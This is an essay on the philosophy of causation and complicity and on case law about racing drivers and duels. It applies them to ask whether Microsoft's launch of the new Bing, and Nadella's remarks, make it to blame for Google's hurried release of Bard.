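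There is some experimental evidence that a rival's risky choices lead people to take more risks themselves. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up 338 participants and had them choose repeatedly between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved a player one step along the track, and an Unsafe choice moved them a step and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately, but it increased the player's risk of a setback at the finish, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Players didn't know when the game would end. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, and that their general appetite for risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held up, but players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had done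 so in the round before. For a player who was level in the race and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were then about 1.8 times as high.

The researchers found this after their planned tests had failed, so it needs repeating, and corporations may behave differently from strangers in a laboratory. They also found signs that players who had fallen behind took more risks, though the evidence for that was weaker. Still, the players were reacting to what an opponent had done, and nobody had taunted them. If Microsoft's conduct did move Google, the experiment suggests that the new Bing is a more likely cause than the interview.

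### Whether Google's own choice breaks the chain

Even if the new Bing hurried Google, Google still decided to release Bard, and it can seem odd to say that one company caused another's decision. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the classic defence of that doubt in *Causation in the Law* (1959). In their example, a man throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken, which catches fire. If an ordinary breeze carries the flames to a forest, he has burned down the forest. But if the flames are dying when a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger has burned it down. When a second person acts freely, deliberately and knowing the facts, in order to exploit what the first has done, Hart and Honoré attribute the harm to the second person alone. Lawyers call such a decision an intervening choice.

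Google's decision to release Bard looks deliberate. Senior leaders made it as a group, over several months, after their own reviewers had told them what was wrong with the product. Unlike a man who pours petrol on a fire to make it spread, they didn't want to do harm by misleading anyone, but they certainly meant to release Bard.

Hart and Honoré accepted that one person can get another to act by threatening, persuading or tempting them, and can be responsible for the result. They thought this differs from the relation between a cigarette and a fire because it works by giving someone a reason to act. For one person to have got another to act in this way, the second must understand what the first has said or done, act at least partly because of it, and form the intention to act only afterwards. The first must also have intended the second to act, unless the first was only giving advice.

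Google understood what Microsoft was doing, and Nadella wanted a response. But before the new Bing appeared, Google already intended to release a chatbot, so Microsoft can't have caused it to do that. At most, Microsoft caused Google to announce the chatbot on the particular Monday it did.

Google could have waited, though it might argue that its choice wasn't really free. Hart and Honoré didn't count an act as fully voluntary if a person did it under pressure, to protect life, property or other legitimate interests, and Google had its search business to protect. However, the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google's contracts had kept it free of genuine competition for more than ten years. They made it the default on devices and browsers that accounted for about half of all searches in the United States, and people entered nine times as many queries on Google as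 on all its rivals combined. No witness at the 2023 trial testified that this kind of AI was a near-term threat to search engines. A company in that position could have taken another six months to build a better chatbot. It would have faced bad press and perhaps a lower share price, but those are ordinary consequences of being careful.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought that Hart and Honoré's rule was too strict. In *Causing Voluntary Actions*, an essay reprinted in his *Doing and Deserving* (1970), he argued that one person can cause another to act even when the other's act is fully voluntary. The more predictable the response, the less reason there is to think it breaks the causal link between the first person's act and the result. Suppose a man insults his neighbour in a crowded shop, knowing that the neighbour always answers an insult with a punch. If shelves are broken in the fight,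 it would be strange to leave the man out of the explanation because the neighbour could have walked away.

On Feinberg's view, Microsoft can have caused Google to race even though Google chose freely. Nadella expected Google to respond and explained to two interviewers why it would have to. In the mixed game, Google goes fast because it is free and thinks clearly, so Microsoft's pressure works through Google's choice.

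But predictability can't be enough by itself. A jeweller who opens a shop in a rough district can predict that somebody will try to rob it, but nobody would say he caused the robbery in any sense relevant to blame. If predictability were enough, Google would also have caused Microsoft's launch, by running a search business so profitable that somebody was bound to compete with it. To distinguish the jeweller from the man who insults his neighbour, Feinberg's view needs a further condition, such as a fault in what the first person did or a purpose behind it.

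Sanford Kadish, a scholar of criminal law, agreed with Hart and Honoré in *Complicity, Cause and Blame* (1985). He argued that however strongly one person influences another, the other could still have chosen differently, so the first person's act never causes the choice in the way a spark causes a fire. On his view, this is why the law needs separate rules for accomplices, which let courts punish someone who encourages a crime without treating him as having caused it.

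Kadish's account fits the way people feel about their own decisions. It fits less well with the way firms and governments plan, which assumes that a lower price or a new product will change what others do. The players in the experiment were free to play Safe in every round, but an opponent's Unsafe move measurably changed the odds that they would. Michael Moore, a legal philosopher, objected more generally in *Causation and Responsibility* (2009) that human choices have causes like everything else, and that it is hard to see why a free choice should stop a causal chain when a gust of wind would not. Kadish could answer that changing the odds is what he means by influence, which would leave a disagreement mostly about which relation to call a "cause."

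Whether Microsoft's influence counts as a "cause" matters less for blame than one might expect. If Feinberg is right, Microsoft can be among the causes of whatever haste it added. If Kadish is right, it can only have influenced Google, but people can be responsible for their influence too, as accomplices are. Hart and Honoré also leave room for responsibility when one party gives another a reason to act. Google's freedom to choose does not, by itself, clear Microsoft on any of these views. Google is still answerable for its own choice, since its leaders had the warnings in front of them.

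### If Google would have raced anyway

The fact that ChatGPT had already alarmed Google is therefore a better defence for Microsoft than Google's freedom to choose. Under the usual legal test, an act causes a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. If Google would have rushed out a chatbot in the spring of 2023 even without the new Bing, then Microsoft did not cause the rush by that test.

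The test gives bad answers when there are several causes and each would have been enough. Suppose two men shoot a third at the same instant, and either bullet would have killed him. He would have died without the first man's shot, and he would have died without the second's, so on this test neither man killed him. Courts reject that conclusion. In 1920 the Supreme Court of Minnesota heard a case in which a fire from a railway engine had merged with another fire before burning a man's property. It held that the railway was liable if its fire was a substantial factor in the damage, even if the other fire would have done the damage alone. In *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), Richard Wright proposed a more exact test, under which an act is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that actually existed and was enough to produce the result. The first bullet counts as a cause because,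 together with conditions that don't include the second bullet, it was enough to kill the man, and those conditions wouldn't have been enough without it. The same is true of the second bullet.

Wright's test doesn't count an act as a cause of something that has already happened. A man who throws a match into a house that has already burned to the ground hasn't burned it down, even though his match would have been enough the day before. Google's leaders declared the code red, set up the fast-track review and lowered the bar for fairness in response to ChatGPT, before Microsoft had launched anything. Microsoft's February launch therefore wasn't even a surplus cause of those decisions. The expectation that Microsoft would use OpenAI's technology may have contributed to the later of those decisions, but that is speculation.

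The release in March is more like the merged fires. By then Google faced both ChatGPT and a working Bing, and either might have been enough to make its leaders overrule their reviewers. If so, neither Microsoft nor OpenAI can excuse itself by pointing to the other. Derek Parfit made the moral version of this argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He held that even if an act makes no difference to anyone on its own, it can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. Otherwise two people could together kill a third without either of them having wronged him.

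Parfit's principle needs a limit, because almost anyone can be put in some set. A newspaper that praised ChatGPT also added a little to the pressure on Google. Parfit counted only the smallest group that would have prevented the harm if all its members had acted differently. Whether Microsoft belongs in that group depends on what Google would have done in March if Microsoft had launched the new Bing but ChatGPT had never appeared. Google probably would have hurried, since an AI search engine from Microsoft threatened its revenue more directly than ChatGPT did. But if ChatGPT alone was so alarming that Google would have released the same Bard on the same day without Bing, and the new Bing never entered its leaders' reasoning, then Microsoft didn't help cause the release, even if it meant to. The published evidence doesn't exclude that.

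An act can also change when something happens without changing whether it happens. David Lewis, in *Causation as Influence* (2000), proposed treating that as causation too: one event influences another if altering the first would have altered whether, when or how the second occurred. The case for Microsoft as a cause is strongest on this test, because if Microsoft had held its event in March, Google would probably not have announced Bard on 6 February. But the test is generous, and would also count a heavy snowfall that delayed the announcement by a day. Blame depends on how much care Google gave up by hurrying, which for the announcement was a few days' preparation and perhaps one check of a fact about a telescope.

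The example of Dana and Lee at the red light illustrates the problem. Suppose a motorcyclist had roared past a minute before Dana pulled up, and Lee had already decided to chase him. Dana then revs and shouts, and Lee pulls away a second sooner and perhaps drives a little faster. Dana didn't cause Lee to race, but may have partly caused Lee's extra speed. If there is a crash further on, nobody may ever be able to tell whether the extra speed caused it.

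## Principal, accomplice or one participant among many

One firm's chief executive said on stage that an AI race was starting, which counts against the common view that nobody chose the race. People often hold that view because each firm hurries in response to the others, and none could end the race by dropping out. They may be tempted to blame the road for a crash in the same way, when nobody can tell which driver's speed caused it. Philosophers who write about shared wrongdoing offer some help in deciding who is to blame, as do judges, who have spent about a century working out who must answer for races between cars.

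### The view that nobody chose the race

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed the underlying idea in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), though she was writing about housing and clothing factories. Her main example is Sandy, a single mother who has to move because a developer is converting her building. She can't afford a flat near her job, so she spends her savings on a car in order to live further out. She finds a flat, but the landlord wants three months' rent in advance, which she no longer has. Sandy and her two children may soon be homeless, although everyone she dealt with treated her decently and followed the rules.

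Young called this structural injustice. Many people and firms pursue their own aims within accepted rules, and together they sustain a system that exposes a large group to domination or deprivation while giving others more opportunities. She thought that everyone who takes part in such a system shares a responsibility to change it, and that the powerful can do more than others. But she didn't think this responsibility carried blame for what had already happened. She reserved blame for people who had done some identifiable wrong of their own, as a landlord would if he turned Sandy away for being a single mother.

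An AI race fits this only roughly, because its dangers would fall on nearly everyone, including the firms' own shareholders, rather than on one disadvantaged group. But the firms in early 2023 mostly followed accepted rules, since no American law limited how soon a company could release a chatbot. The people at risk also had no say in the pace.

Young's account is harder to apply to someone who announces that he wants the process to begin. Suppose a landlord in Sandy's city had said on television that rents would start climbing that day and that he hoped the other landlords would join in. Rents might have climbed anyway, but he could not say afterwards, as the other landlords could, that he had only gone along with the market.

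Maeve McKeown, a political theorist, thought Young had been too gentle with the powerful. In *With Power Comes Responsibility* (2024) she divided structural injustice into pure, avoidable and deliberate kinds. It is pure when nobody intends it and everyone is too constrained to prevent it, avoidable when some parties have the power to change things but don't use it, and deliberate when powerful parties keep it going because they profit from it.

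Google and OpenAI both seem to have had a choice about joining the race. Google could have waited without serious harm. OpenAI released ChatGPT when Google was still keeping its own chatbot mostly private, so it has a weaker claim than Google to have been pressured by a race already under way.

Microsoft comes closest to McKeown's deliberate kind. Nadella said he wanted a contest, and he had worked out how Microsoft would gain from it. But the deliberate kind requires power over the process as well as an interest in it, and by February 2023 Microsoft couldn't have stopped the race, because Google was already responding to ChatGPT. Nadella also wanted the contest, not the loss of care that makes a race dangerous. A clothing company that fights to keep wages low in its suppliers' factories wants what harms the workers, but nothing Nadella said shows a similar aim.

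A race can have structural causes and still include a party that welcomed it and tried to speed it up. This refutes the claim that nobody chose anything, but it doesn't settle whether Microsoft is responsible for what Google did.

### Acting together and acting at the same time

Chiara Lepora, a doctor who had worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin wrote *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) partly with aid agencies in mind. In the refugee camps set up after the Rwandan genocide, food and medicine meant for refugees also sustained men who had done the killing. Lepora and Goodin needed a way to say that aid workers might be complicit without calling them killers. On their account, a principal's act is part of the wrong itself, while a contributor's act only helps it happen. A contributor is complicit if she knew, or should have known, that she was helping and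 her help could have made a difference. People who plan or carry out a wrong together are co-principals.

On this view, Microsoft's role depends on how one describes the wrong. If the wrong was releasing Bard in March after Google's own reviewers had said it wasn't ready, Google is the principal, because it released Bard. Nothing Microsoft or OpenAI did was part of that release, so each can be at most a contributor. If the wrong was instead that Microsoft released the new Bing with too little testing, Microsoft is the principal, OpenAI is either a co-principal or a very close contributor because it supplied the model and worked on the safeguards, and Google is not involved.

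If the wrong was the race itself, though, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all look like principals, regardless of who provoked whom. One firm can't race alone, and each firm's haste is part of the race.

People who disagree about whether Microsoft was a principal are therefore partly disagreeing about how to describe the wrong. The narrower descriptions seem safer, because an unready product does its harm by reaching people, and a company decided to release each product. But they miss that each firm's haste gave the others a reason to hurry, which describing the wrong as "the race" captures. Still, Lepora and Goodin's co-principals generally share a plan, unlike rivals.

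Christopher Kutz, a philosopher of law, argued in *Complicity* (2000) that even without a full plan, people act together if each intends to do his or her part in something the group does. On his view, anyone who takes part with that intention is accountable for what the group does, even if his or her own part made no difference. His best-known example is the bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that no single crew's bombs made much difference to the firestorm, yet every crew intended to help destroy the city. Kutz found it harder to explain accountability when many people cause harm without a common project, as drivers do when their cars damage the atmosphere.

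Microsoft and OpenAI easily meet Kutz's test. They launched the new Bing as a common project, and each is accountable for whatever was wrong with it. Microsoft and Google are a harder case, because competitors can still be doing something together. John Searle pointed out in a 1990 essay on collective intentions that two prizefighters cooperate in putting on a fight while each tries to knock the other out. A man who hits a stranger in an alley isn't cooperating with anybody. Dana and Lee, the drivers at the red light, are like the prizefighters. Each intends that they race each other, and if Lee turned off for home, Dana would no longer be racing, however fast Dana drove.

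Microsoft would have gone on with the new Bing even if Google had dropped out. Google had announced Bard the day before Nadella invited it to come out and dance, and had its own reasons for doing so. His invitation sounds like a proposal to do something together, but there is no sign that Google's leaders thought they were accepting one. Each company intended to release its own product and knew that the other was doing the same. On Kutz's account, that isn't enough to make either one accountable for what the other did.

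This answer is clear, but perhaps too convenient for the companies. Two firms could push each other to keep lowering their standards, and neither would share in the other's wrong as long as they never cooperated. Courts have rejected the equivalent answer in cases about racing drivers.

### Two cars on a public road

Two teenagers, Ronald Bierczynski and Robert Race, were driving separate cars to the same workplace near Wilmington, Delaware. Cecil Rogers, who was nearly killed in the crash that followed, said they came down a hill almost side by side at 55 or 60 miles an hour, where the limit was 25. Race, who was on the wrong side of the road, swerved back in behind Bierczynski, lost control and slid sideways for about 300 feet. He hit a stationary car carrying Rogers and his daughter Susan. Bierczynski stayed in his own lane and stopped about 35 feet short of the collision without hitting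 anyone.

In *Bierczynski v. Rogers* (1968), the Supreme Court of Delaware rejected Bierczynski's appeal against a jury verdict that he and another driver, named Race, were both liable. The judges held that people who race on a highway act in concert, and that each is liable when another racer injures a third person, "because he has induced and encouraged the tort" (a civil wrong for which the victim can sue). Both boys denied racing, but the judges thought it unimportant whether the contest was technically a race. They considered it improper racing even if Bierczynski had only kept up his speed to stop Race from passing him.

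That last point bears more on Google than on Microsoft. Google never agreed to race, and it may only have wanted to avoid being overtaken. The Delaware judges wouldn't have accepted that as a defence, and they didn't ask which of the boys had started the race.

Seven years earlier, in *Nelson v. Nason* (1961), the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts had explained how drivers can race without an agreement. David Nason, a 16-year-old in a pickup truck, followed Ronald Perham's convertible at 70 miles an hour or more, with about a foot between their bumpers, and later overtook it. Shortly afterwards, Perham came round a curve at over 70, lost control and hit an oncoming truck, killing himself and his passenger, Oliver Nelson. Nason denied racing or agreeing to race. The court held that Nelson's family didn't need direct testimony of an agreement. A jury could reasonably infer that Nason's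 close pursuit and overtaking had made Perham drive too fast in the moments that followed. The court found "evidence of challenge and response" in the speeds and positions of the two vehicles.

By that standard, a company can challenge a rival simply by launching a product, without taunting it in an interview. The new Bing competed directly with Google's most important business, and the release of Bard in March seems to have been at least partly a response.

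Criminal courts reason in a similar way. Open Casebook's *The General Part*, a law-school collection, reprints *Velazquez v. State*, a 1990 decision in which a Florida appeals court surveyed the racing cases. The court quotes an example from a textbook in which two men drive furiously along a highway, "each inciting and abetting the other," until one of them runs someone over. The driver who hits the victim is a principal in the first degree, regardless of who incited the other first, and the other driver is a principal in the second degree, an old name for an accomplice who is present at the crime.

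If these rules applied to chatbots, and Bard had injured someone through Google's carelessness, Google would be the principal and Microsoft the accomplice. If Bing had caused the injury through Microsoft's carelessness, Microsoft would be the principal and Google the accomplice. OpenAI is like the motorcyclist who roared past before Dana pulled up at the light, except that OpenAI also supplied the model behind Bing. It would be an accomplice in any harm Bing caused. It also arguably did more than Microsoft to hurry Google, though nothing suggests that it was trying to.

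So courts can treat rivals as joint wrongdoers even when they have no common plan, and Kutz's test is stricter than theirs. But the racing rule depends on some facts missing from the contest between Microsoft and Google. Bierczynski admitted to driving at 45 mph in a 25 mph zone, so he was in the wrong regardless of what the other boy did. A firm that quickly releases a well-tested product has done nothing comparable to speeding, and it would be strange to hold it liable for a rival's carelessness merely because the two were competing. The charge against Microsoft requires that Microsoft itself was hasty, or at least that it intended to make Google hasty.

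The Delaware judges also assumed that racers encourage each other. That is nearly always true of two teenagers on a hill, but between Microsoft and Google the encouragement probably ran mostly one way, since Microsoft would have launched regardless of what Google did. The judges' reason, strictly applied, would therefore make Microsoft answerable for some of Google's haste, but not Google for Microsoft's. Nadella's interviews would matter in such a case because they are evidence that Microsoft hoped its launch would get a response. But Nason encouraged Perham just as effectively without saying a word, so a firm can become an accomplice in a rival's wrong by racing alongside it as well as by provoking it.

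Finally, both cases were about money. If Race couldn't pay, Rogers could collect the whole sum from Bierczynski, and judges have good reason to let an injured family collect from one driver when the other has no money. That doesn't mean they thought the two boys were equally to blame. In many states, defendants who have paid a victim can then divide the cost between themselves according to fault, and the driver who started the race might well owe more.

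### When the victim is the other racer

Courts have paid more attention to who started a race when one racer died and prosecutors charged the survivor, but they have reached different results.

In Pennsylvania a driver named Root accepted another man's challenge to race at night on a three-lane rural highway. They reached 70 to 90 miles an hour. Root was ahead, in his proper lane, when the road narrowed towards a bridge. The other man tried to overtake, crossed the white line into the path of a truck and died. A jury convicted Root of involuntary manslaughter, which in Pennsylvania covered unintended deaths caused by reckless conduct. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania reversed the conviction in *Commonwealth v. Root* (1961).

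The dead man had challenged Root, but the judges mentioned this only in setting out the facts, not as a reason for clearing him. They held that a criminal conviction needs a more direct cause than a civil suit does. Otherwise, for example, a truck driver whose double-parking made his employer liable for damages might be guilty of manslaughter if a passing car killed somebody walking round the truck. They added that even the looser civil test would have cleared Root, because the other driver had seen the danger and chosen to swerve, an intervening choice of the kind that Hart and Honoré described. On this reasoning Root would have gone free even if he had issued the challenge himself. Justice Eagen dissented because he thought Root had helped to create the whole dangerous situation, and that the dead man's swerve was "a natural reaction to the stimulus of the situation." That is close to Feinberg's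 view that a predictable response doesn't break the causal link.

The Florida court in *Velazquez* sided with Pennsylvania on this point. Isaac Velazquez and Adalberto Alvarez, who had just met at a Hardee's, agreed to a quarter-mile race and finished it safely. Alvarez then turned his car round and raced back towards the start at an estimated 123 miles an hour, with Velazquez behind him at 98. Neither could stop at the end of the road. Alvarez, who had been drinking and wore no seat belt, was thrown across a canal and died. Velazquez landed in the water and swam out.

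The judges held that Alvarez had in effect killed himself and that it would be unjust to convict Velazquez. They gave a little weight to who had started it, stressing that the run back was Alvarez's idea alone. They also quoted a treatise that attributed such rulings to a feeling that nobody should be held responsible for the death of "an equally willing and foolhardy participant." A man goaded into racing might be less than equally willing, so on this explanation it might matter who did the goading. But the judges said Velazquez would have been guilty as an accomplice if the two had killed a passing motorist.

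New York took a different approach. In June 2001, Kevin Hart raced Michael Vasipolli's Lamborghini through a Long Island suburb at about 85 miles an hour, in a Corvette he had fitted with a roll bar and a more powerful engine. Vasipolli crossed the yellow line to pass a slower car and hit an oncoming vehicle. Vasipolli and its driver, Glen Jacofsky, died, and Jacofsky's wife Amy was injured. A jury convicted Hart of manslaughter for both deaths and of assault for Amy Jacofsky's injuries.

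Hart argued on appeal that Vasipolli had raced voluntarily and that the Corvette had never touched the Lamborghini. In *People v Hart* (2004), the Appellate Division, Second Department, upheld all the convictions. The judges said the jury could reasonably conclude from the testimony of Vasipolli's wife, who was in the car with him, that Hart had "instigated the drag race." Based on this, the speeds and the weaving through traffic, they held that Hart had set in motion the events that killed Vasipolli and should have foreseen an accident. They cited *Root* as a decision that went the other way.

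So at least one court has treated who began a race as relevant, but only to whether Hart had caused his rival's death. It convicted him over the Jacofskys as an accomplice. Under New York law a person can be an accomplice by intentionally aiding someone else's reckless conduct, and the judges held that Hart had done so "by participating in the drag race." They did not mention instigation in that part of the ruling, and the same reasoning would have applied to him if Vasipolli had issued the challenge.

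In the AI case, Google's shareholders are in something like Vasipolli's position. Who started the contest would matter to whether Microsoft was responsible for their losses when Google's announcement of Bard went badly. But people who worry about an AI race are worried about harm to the public, who are in the Jacofskys' position. For that kind of harm, American courts hold racers liable for taking part, and having instigated the race adds nothing to their liability. It might still affect how severely a judge punishes the instigator, as the sentencing rules for leaders suggest.

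### Challenges to a duel

English judges faced much the same question in a duelling case long before cars existed. John Bird demanded money that Richard Taverner owed him. Taverner promised to pay as soon as he could, but Bird wanted revenge and challenged him to a duel. Most of the witnesses agreed that Bird alone had provoked the fight and that Taverner had wanted to make peace. Taverner gave in when Bird threatened to proclaim him a coward. He then chose the time, place and weapon, and killed Bird.

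At the 1616 trial, reported as *R v Taverner*, the judges recognised that, law aside, the circumstances were strongly in Taverner's favour, but they told the jury to convict him of murder. Chief Justice Coke said it was "not material in the law who begins the quarrel." Another judge, Doddridge, pointed out that Taverner had fought on a Sunday, after hearing a sermon that morning on the text "Thou shalt not kill." The jury found him guilty and the court sentenced him to hang.

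Coke's rule makes the person who answers a challenge fully responsible for what he does, as Google is for Bard, but it doesn't make the challenger innocent. Bird, the challenger, was dead, but one who survived could face a charge of his own. The Indiana Supreme Court noted in 1841, quoting Coke, that challenging someone was an offence at common law even if no fight followed. In 1838 the court in *Commonwealth v. Lambert* said that sending letters intended to provoke a duel was also a misdemeanour, because it tended to cause a violent breach of the peace.

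In *R v Phillips* (1805), the Court of King's Bench had already held that a man commits an offence if he tries to provoke someone else into challenging him to a duel. A man who wanted a duel therefore could not avoid liability by getting his opponent to send the challenge.

In *Aulger v. People* (1864), the Illinois Supreme Court reversed Charles Aulger's conviction for sending a challenge. The letter in the case called its recipient a coward and told him to name the day for a fight with knives. The judges reversed the conviction partly because the letter wasn't a challenge and seemed "rather to invite one." In England, after *Phillips*, inviting a challenge might have been an offence in itself.

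Nadella's hope that Google would come out and show it could dance has some of the spirit of that letter, though it was much more polite. The comparison helps the case against Microsoft in one way, because judges could treat provocation as a wrong of its own, complete when the letter was sent or delivered, without deciding whether it made the sender more guilty of any killing that followed. But they punished it because a duel was always a crime against the peace, whereas Google could have answered Nadella with a better and safer search engine. Only someone who means to provoke a reckless response, or knows that one is very likely, is doing what the duelling offences were meant to stop.

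### Longer sentences for leaders

American federal judges give some offenders a longer sentence for their part in getting others to act. The federal sentencing guidelines assign each crime a level, and a higher level brings a longer recommended sentence. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Aggravating and Mitigating Role Adjustments* (2026) explains that guideline 3B1.1 adds four levels for an organiser or leader of a crime that had five or more participants or was "otherwise extensive." A manager or supervisor of such a crime gets three extra levels, and anyone in one of these roles in a smaller crime gets two. For a first offender at level 20, a four-level increase raises the recommended sentence from 33–41 months to 51–63.

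The leader and the followers can all be guilty of the same crime. The adjustment increases the leader's punishment without changing who is a principal or an accomplice, because the guideline's stated concern is "relative responsibility." It is therefore the kind of aggravating factor that Microsoft's critics need for their argument.

The federal sentencing increase for organisers and leaders applies to people who direct others, and Nadella directed nobody at Google. Judges look at who made the decisions, did the planning, recruited accomplices and claimed the larger share of the proceeds, and at how much control each person had over the rest. Some federal courts require less control than others. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, has held that an organiser needs only "the ability and influence necessary to coordinate the activities of others." Microsoft didn't meet even that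 standard, because it could influence Google but couldn't coordinate anything Google did. In 2024 the Second Circuit, in New York, refused to count a drug dealer as a leader because he was in effect an independent middleman with no authority to make decisions for the others.

Partners of roughly equal guilt get no increase. In a 1995 case before the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, Ronning argued that he and his only accomplice were equals. The government replied that Ronning was the leader because clients looked to him and he controlled the money. Microsoft had some hold of that kind over OpenAI, which relied on its money, but none over Google.

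Of the factors on the list, recruiting accomplices is the closest to provoking a rival. But a recruiter brings in someone who would otherwise have stayed out, and Google had already been working on its answer to ChatGPT for weeks when Nadella spoke to The Verge.

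## Whether aiming to provoke makes the blame worse

Microsoft directed nobody at Google, so a rule written for ringleaders doesn't fit it. Someone who finds Nadella's remark damning probably has a simpler idea in mind, which is that trying to get another party to do wrong is worse than just seeing it coming. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Hurrying AI out at the cost of caution is wrong.
2. Microsoft aimed at Google's hurrying.
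3. Aiming at another party's wrong is worse than merely foreseeing it.
4. So Microsoft is more to blame than a firm that only foresaw Google's hurrying.

If the firm in the last line were Microsoft's twin, it would launch the same product on the same day and hurry Google exactly as much as Microsoft did, if at all, but its chief executive would have no wish for Google to respond. Any doubts about whether Microsoft hurried Google would then apply equally to both firms, which would differ only in their aim.

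Defenders of competition would dispute premise 1, but the argument has a gap even if they are wrong. Under premise 1, hurrying at the cost of caution is wrong, but premise 2 is only about hurrying. A company can release a product sooner by adding engineers or dropping features, and there is nothing wrong with that. If Nadella hoped for that kind of hurrying, he wasn't aiming at a wrong, and premise 3 doesn't apply to him. To close the gap, a critic would have to show that Microsoft aimed at careless hurrying, and nothing in Nadella's interviews supports that.

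### Wanting a response without wanting a careless one

A critic might reply that this excuses Nadella on a technicality. If Google's chatbot wasn't ready in early 2023, then wanting Google to release it soon meant wanting it released before it was ready, even if Nadella didn't think of it that way.

Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. An agent's aim is what it acts to achieve, its means are what it uses to achieve it, and a side effect is something it merely foresees. Galvão (2021), in *Doutrina do Duplo Efeito*, describes the problem as how to explain the difference between intending an effect and merely foreseeing it. Jonathan Bennett gives the example of a pilot who bombs civilians so that their frightened government will surrender. The pilot says he never intended anyone to die, because he needed the civilians only to seem dead until the war was over and would have been delighted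 if they could then have got up and gone home. Hardly anyone would accept this defense, but it is difficult to say exactly what is wrong with it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, no clear solution has emerged.

Nadella can claim more plausibly than the pilot that he didn't intend the harm. No bomb can make a whole city look dead for a year without killing its people, but a company can respond to a rival quickly and still be careful. Google did so in part, giving Bard to selected testers before the public and keeping AI summaries out of ordinary search results until 2024. Nadella also set no deadline, and his reasoning about margins didn't depend on Google being careless. If Google had released an excellent, well-tested chatbot that autumn, it would still have been responding to Microsoft and would still have had to pay for the extra computing.

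Warren Quinn proposed a way round the problem in 1989. He used the term "direct agency" for cases where an agent deliberately involves the victims in something in order to further his purpose through their involvement. He thought harm caused this way needed more justification than other harm. The pilot can't escape this test by saying he only needed people to look dead, because he was using them either way.

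Quinn's test counts against Microsoft's treatment of Google, but much less against its treatment of the public. Nadella wanted to involve Google, partly because Google would have to spend money to protect its margins. But his plan didn't depend on involving the people a careless chatbot might mislead. He was using a very large company that could look after itself, and companies are generally free to cost each other money by competing.

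A weaker version of the argument avoids these objections. Suppose a man dares a friend to follow him across a fast river. He doesn't want the friend to drown, or even to swim badly, but he knows the friend is a poor judge of rivers. Another man swims across without a word, knowing that the friend will probably follow. If the friend gets into trouble, the first man seems somewhat more to blame, because he encouraged the risky swim. Similarly, Microsoft might be somewhat more to blame than its twin if Nadella encouraged a response that he expected to be careless. But the critic would have to show that Nadella expected carelessness, and there is evidence only that he could have expected it.

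### The doctrine of double effect

The most developed case for premise 3, that aiming at a wrong is worse than foreseeing it, comes from the doctrine of double effect. Under this doctrine, a person may sometimes cause a serious harm as a side effect of pursuing something good, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good. The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas is credited with introducing it. Augustine had taught that a private person may not kill even in self-defence. Aquinas replied that one act can have two effects, saving one's life and killing the attacker, and that a person who intends only the first may act, provided he uses no more force than he needs.

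Later Catholic writers turned this into a set of conditions. In Joseph Mangan's 1949 version, the act must be good or at least neutral in itself, the agent must intend only the good effect, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and there must be a serious enough reason for allowing the bad effect. The standard illustration compares Bennett's kind of pilot, a terror bomber, with a tactical bomber who attacks a military target knowing that the bombs will also kill civilians nearby. Even if both are certain to kill the same number of civilians, many people think that only the tactical bomber is permitted to attack.

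If Google's carelessness was at most a side effect, Microsoft looks like the tactical bomber, but that isn't a full defence. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a doctor can't justify treating the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine by saying that he merely foresaw the death. The harm must also be in proportion to the good, and plausible versions of the doctrine require the agent to keep the harm as small as possible. Michael Walzer argued in 1977 that agents who foresee such harm must accept some extra risk, or give up some benefit, to reduce it.

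Microsoft has no obvious answer to Walzer's requirement. A firm can't make its rival careful, but it can avoid making care harder. Nadella could have said that he hoped Google would take its time, or that he would think less of a competitor that released something unsafe. Either would only have made his remark less memorable. He told Patel how Microsoft tried to keep its own product safe, then said he hoped Google would come out and dance, but he didn't mention Google taking care. This omission is a better ground for blame than his supposed aim, because it can be judged without knowing what he intended. But the twin might also have said nothing about Google's safety, in which case the omission counts against both firms.

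### Thomson and Scanlon on intention

Judith Jarvis Thomson thought the doctrine of double effect was wrong to make an act's permissibility depend on the agent's intention. In one of her examples, a dying patient in great pain asks for the only drug that will relieve it, and the drug will also kill him. One doctor might give it intending to end the pain by ending his life. Another might give the same dose intending only to end the pain, knowing that he will die. Thomson found it implausible that the first doctor acts impermissibly and the second doesn't, when the patient gets the same drug with the same result.

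T. M. Scanlon agreed with her and added a case about a prime minister in *Moral Dimensions* (2008), which Wołk (2025) discusses at length in *Thomas M. Scanlon’s Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect*. An air force commander plans to bomb a munitions plant. The raid will kill some civilians, and their deaths will probably weaken support for the war. If he asks the prime minister whether the raid is permissible, it would be absurd for her to answer that it depends on whether he would intend the deaths or only foresee them. She should ask what the raid will do and whether that is justified.

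The same goes for Microsoft. If a director had asked in January 2023 whether it was acceptable for the company to launch the new Bing, a sensible answer would have depended on whether the product was safe, and perhaps on how it would affect the market, but not on whether Nadella hoped to make Google uncomfortable.

But Scanlon still thought that intentions matter morally. In Scanlon and Dancy's papers on intention and permissibility, he distinguished between using a principle beforehand, to decide what to do, and using it afterwards, to judge how somebody decided. Intentions matter mostly to the second. In his later book he called this the "meaning" of an act, which is the significance, for the agent and for others, of the agent's willingness to do it for the reasons he has. Gibbard's review of the book, *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, illustrates the difference with a tyrant who spares an innocent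 man from torture only because it will bring good publicity. The tyrant does what he should, but the man he spares has learned something alarming about him.

Scanlon sees blame as a response to this meaning. On his view, we blame someone when we change our relationship with them because of what their conduct shows about their concern for others. He could therefore blame the doctor who gave the drug only to end the patient's life, while agreeing that giving it was permissible.

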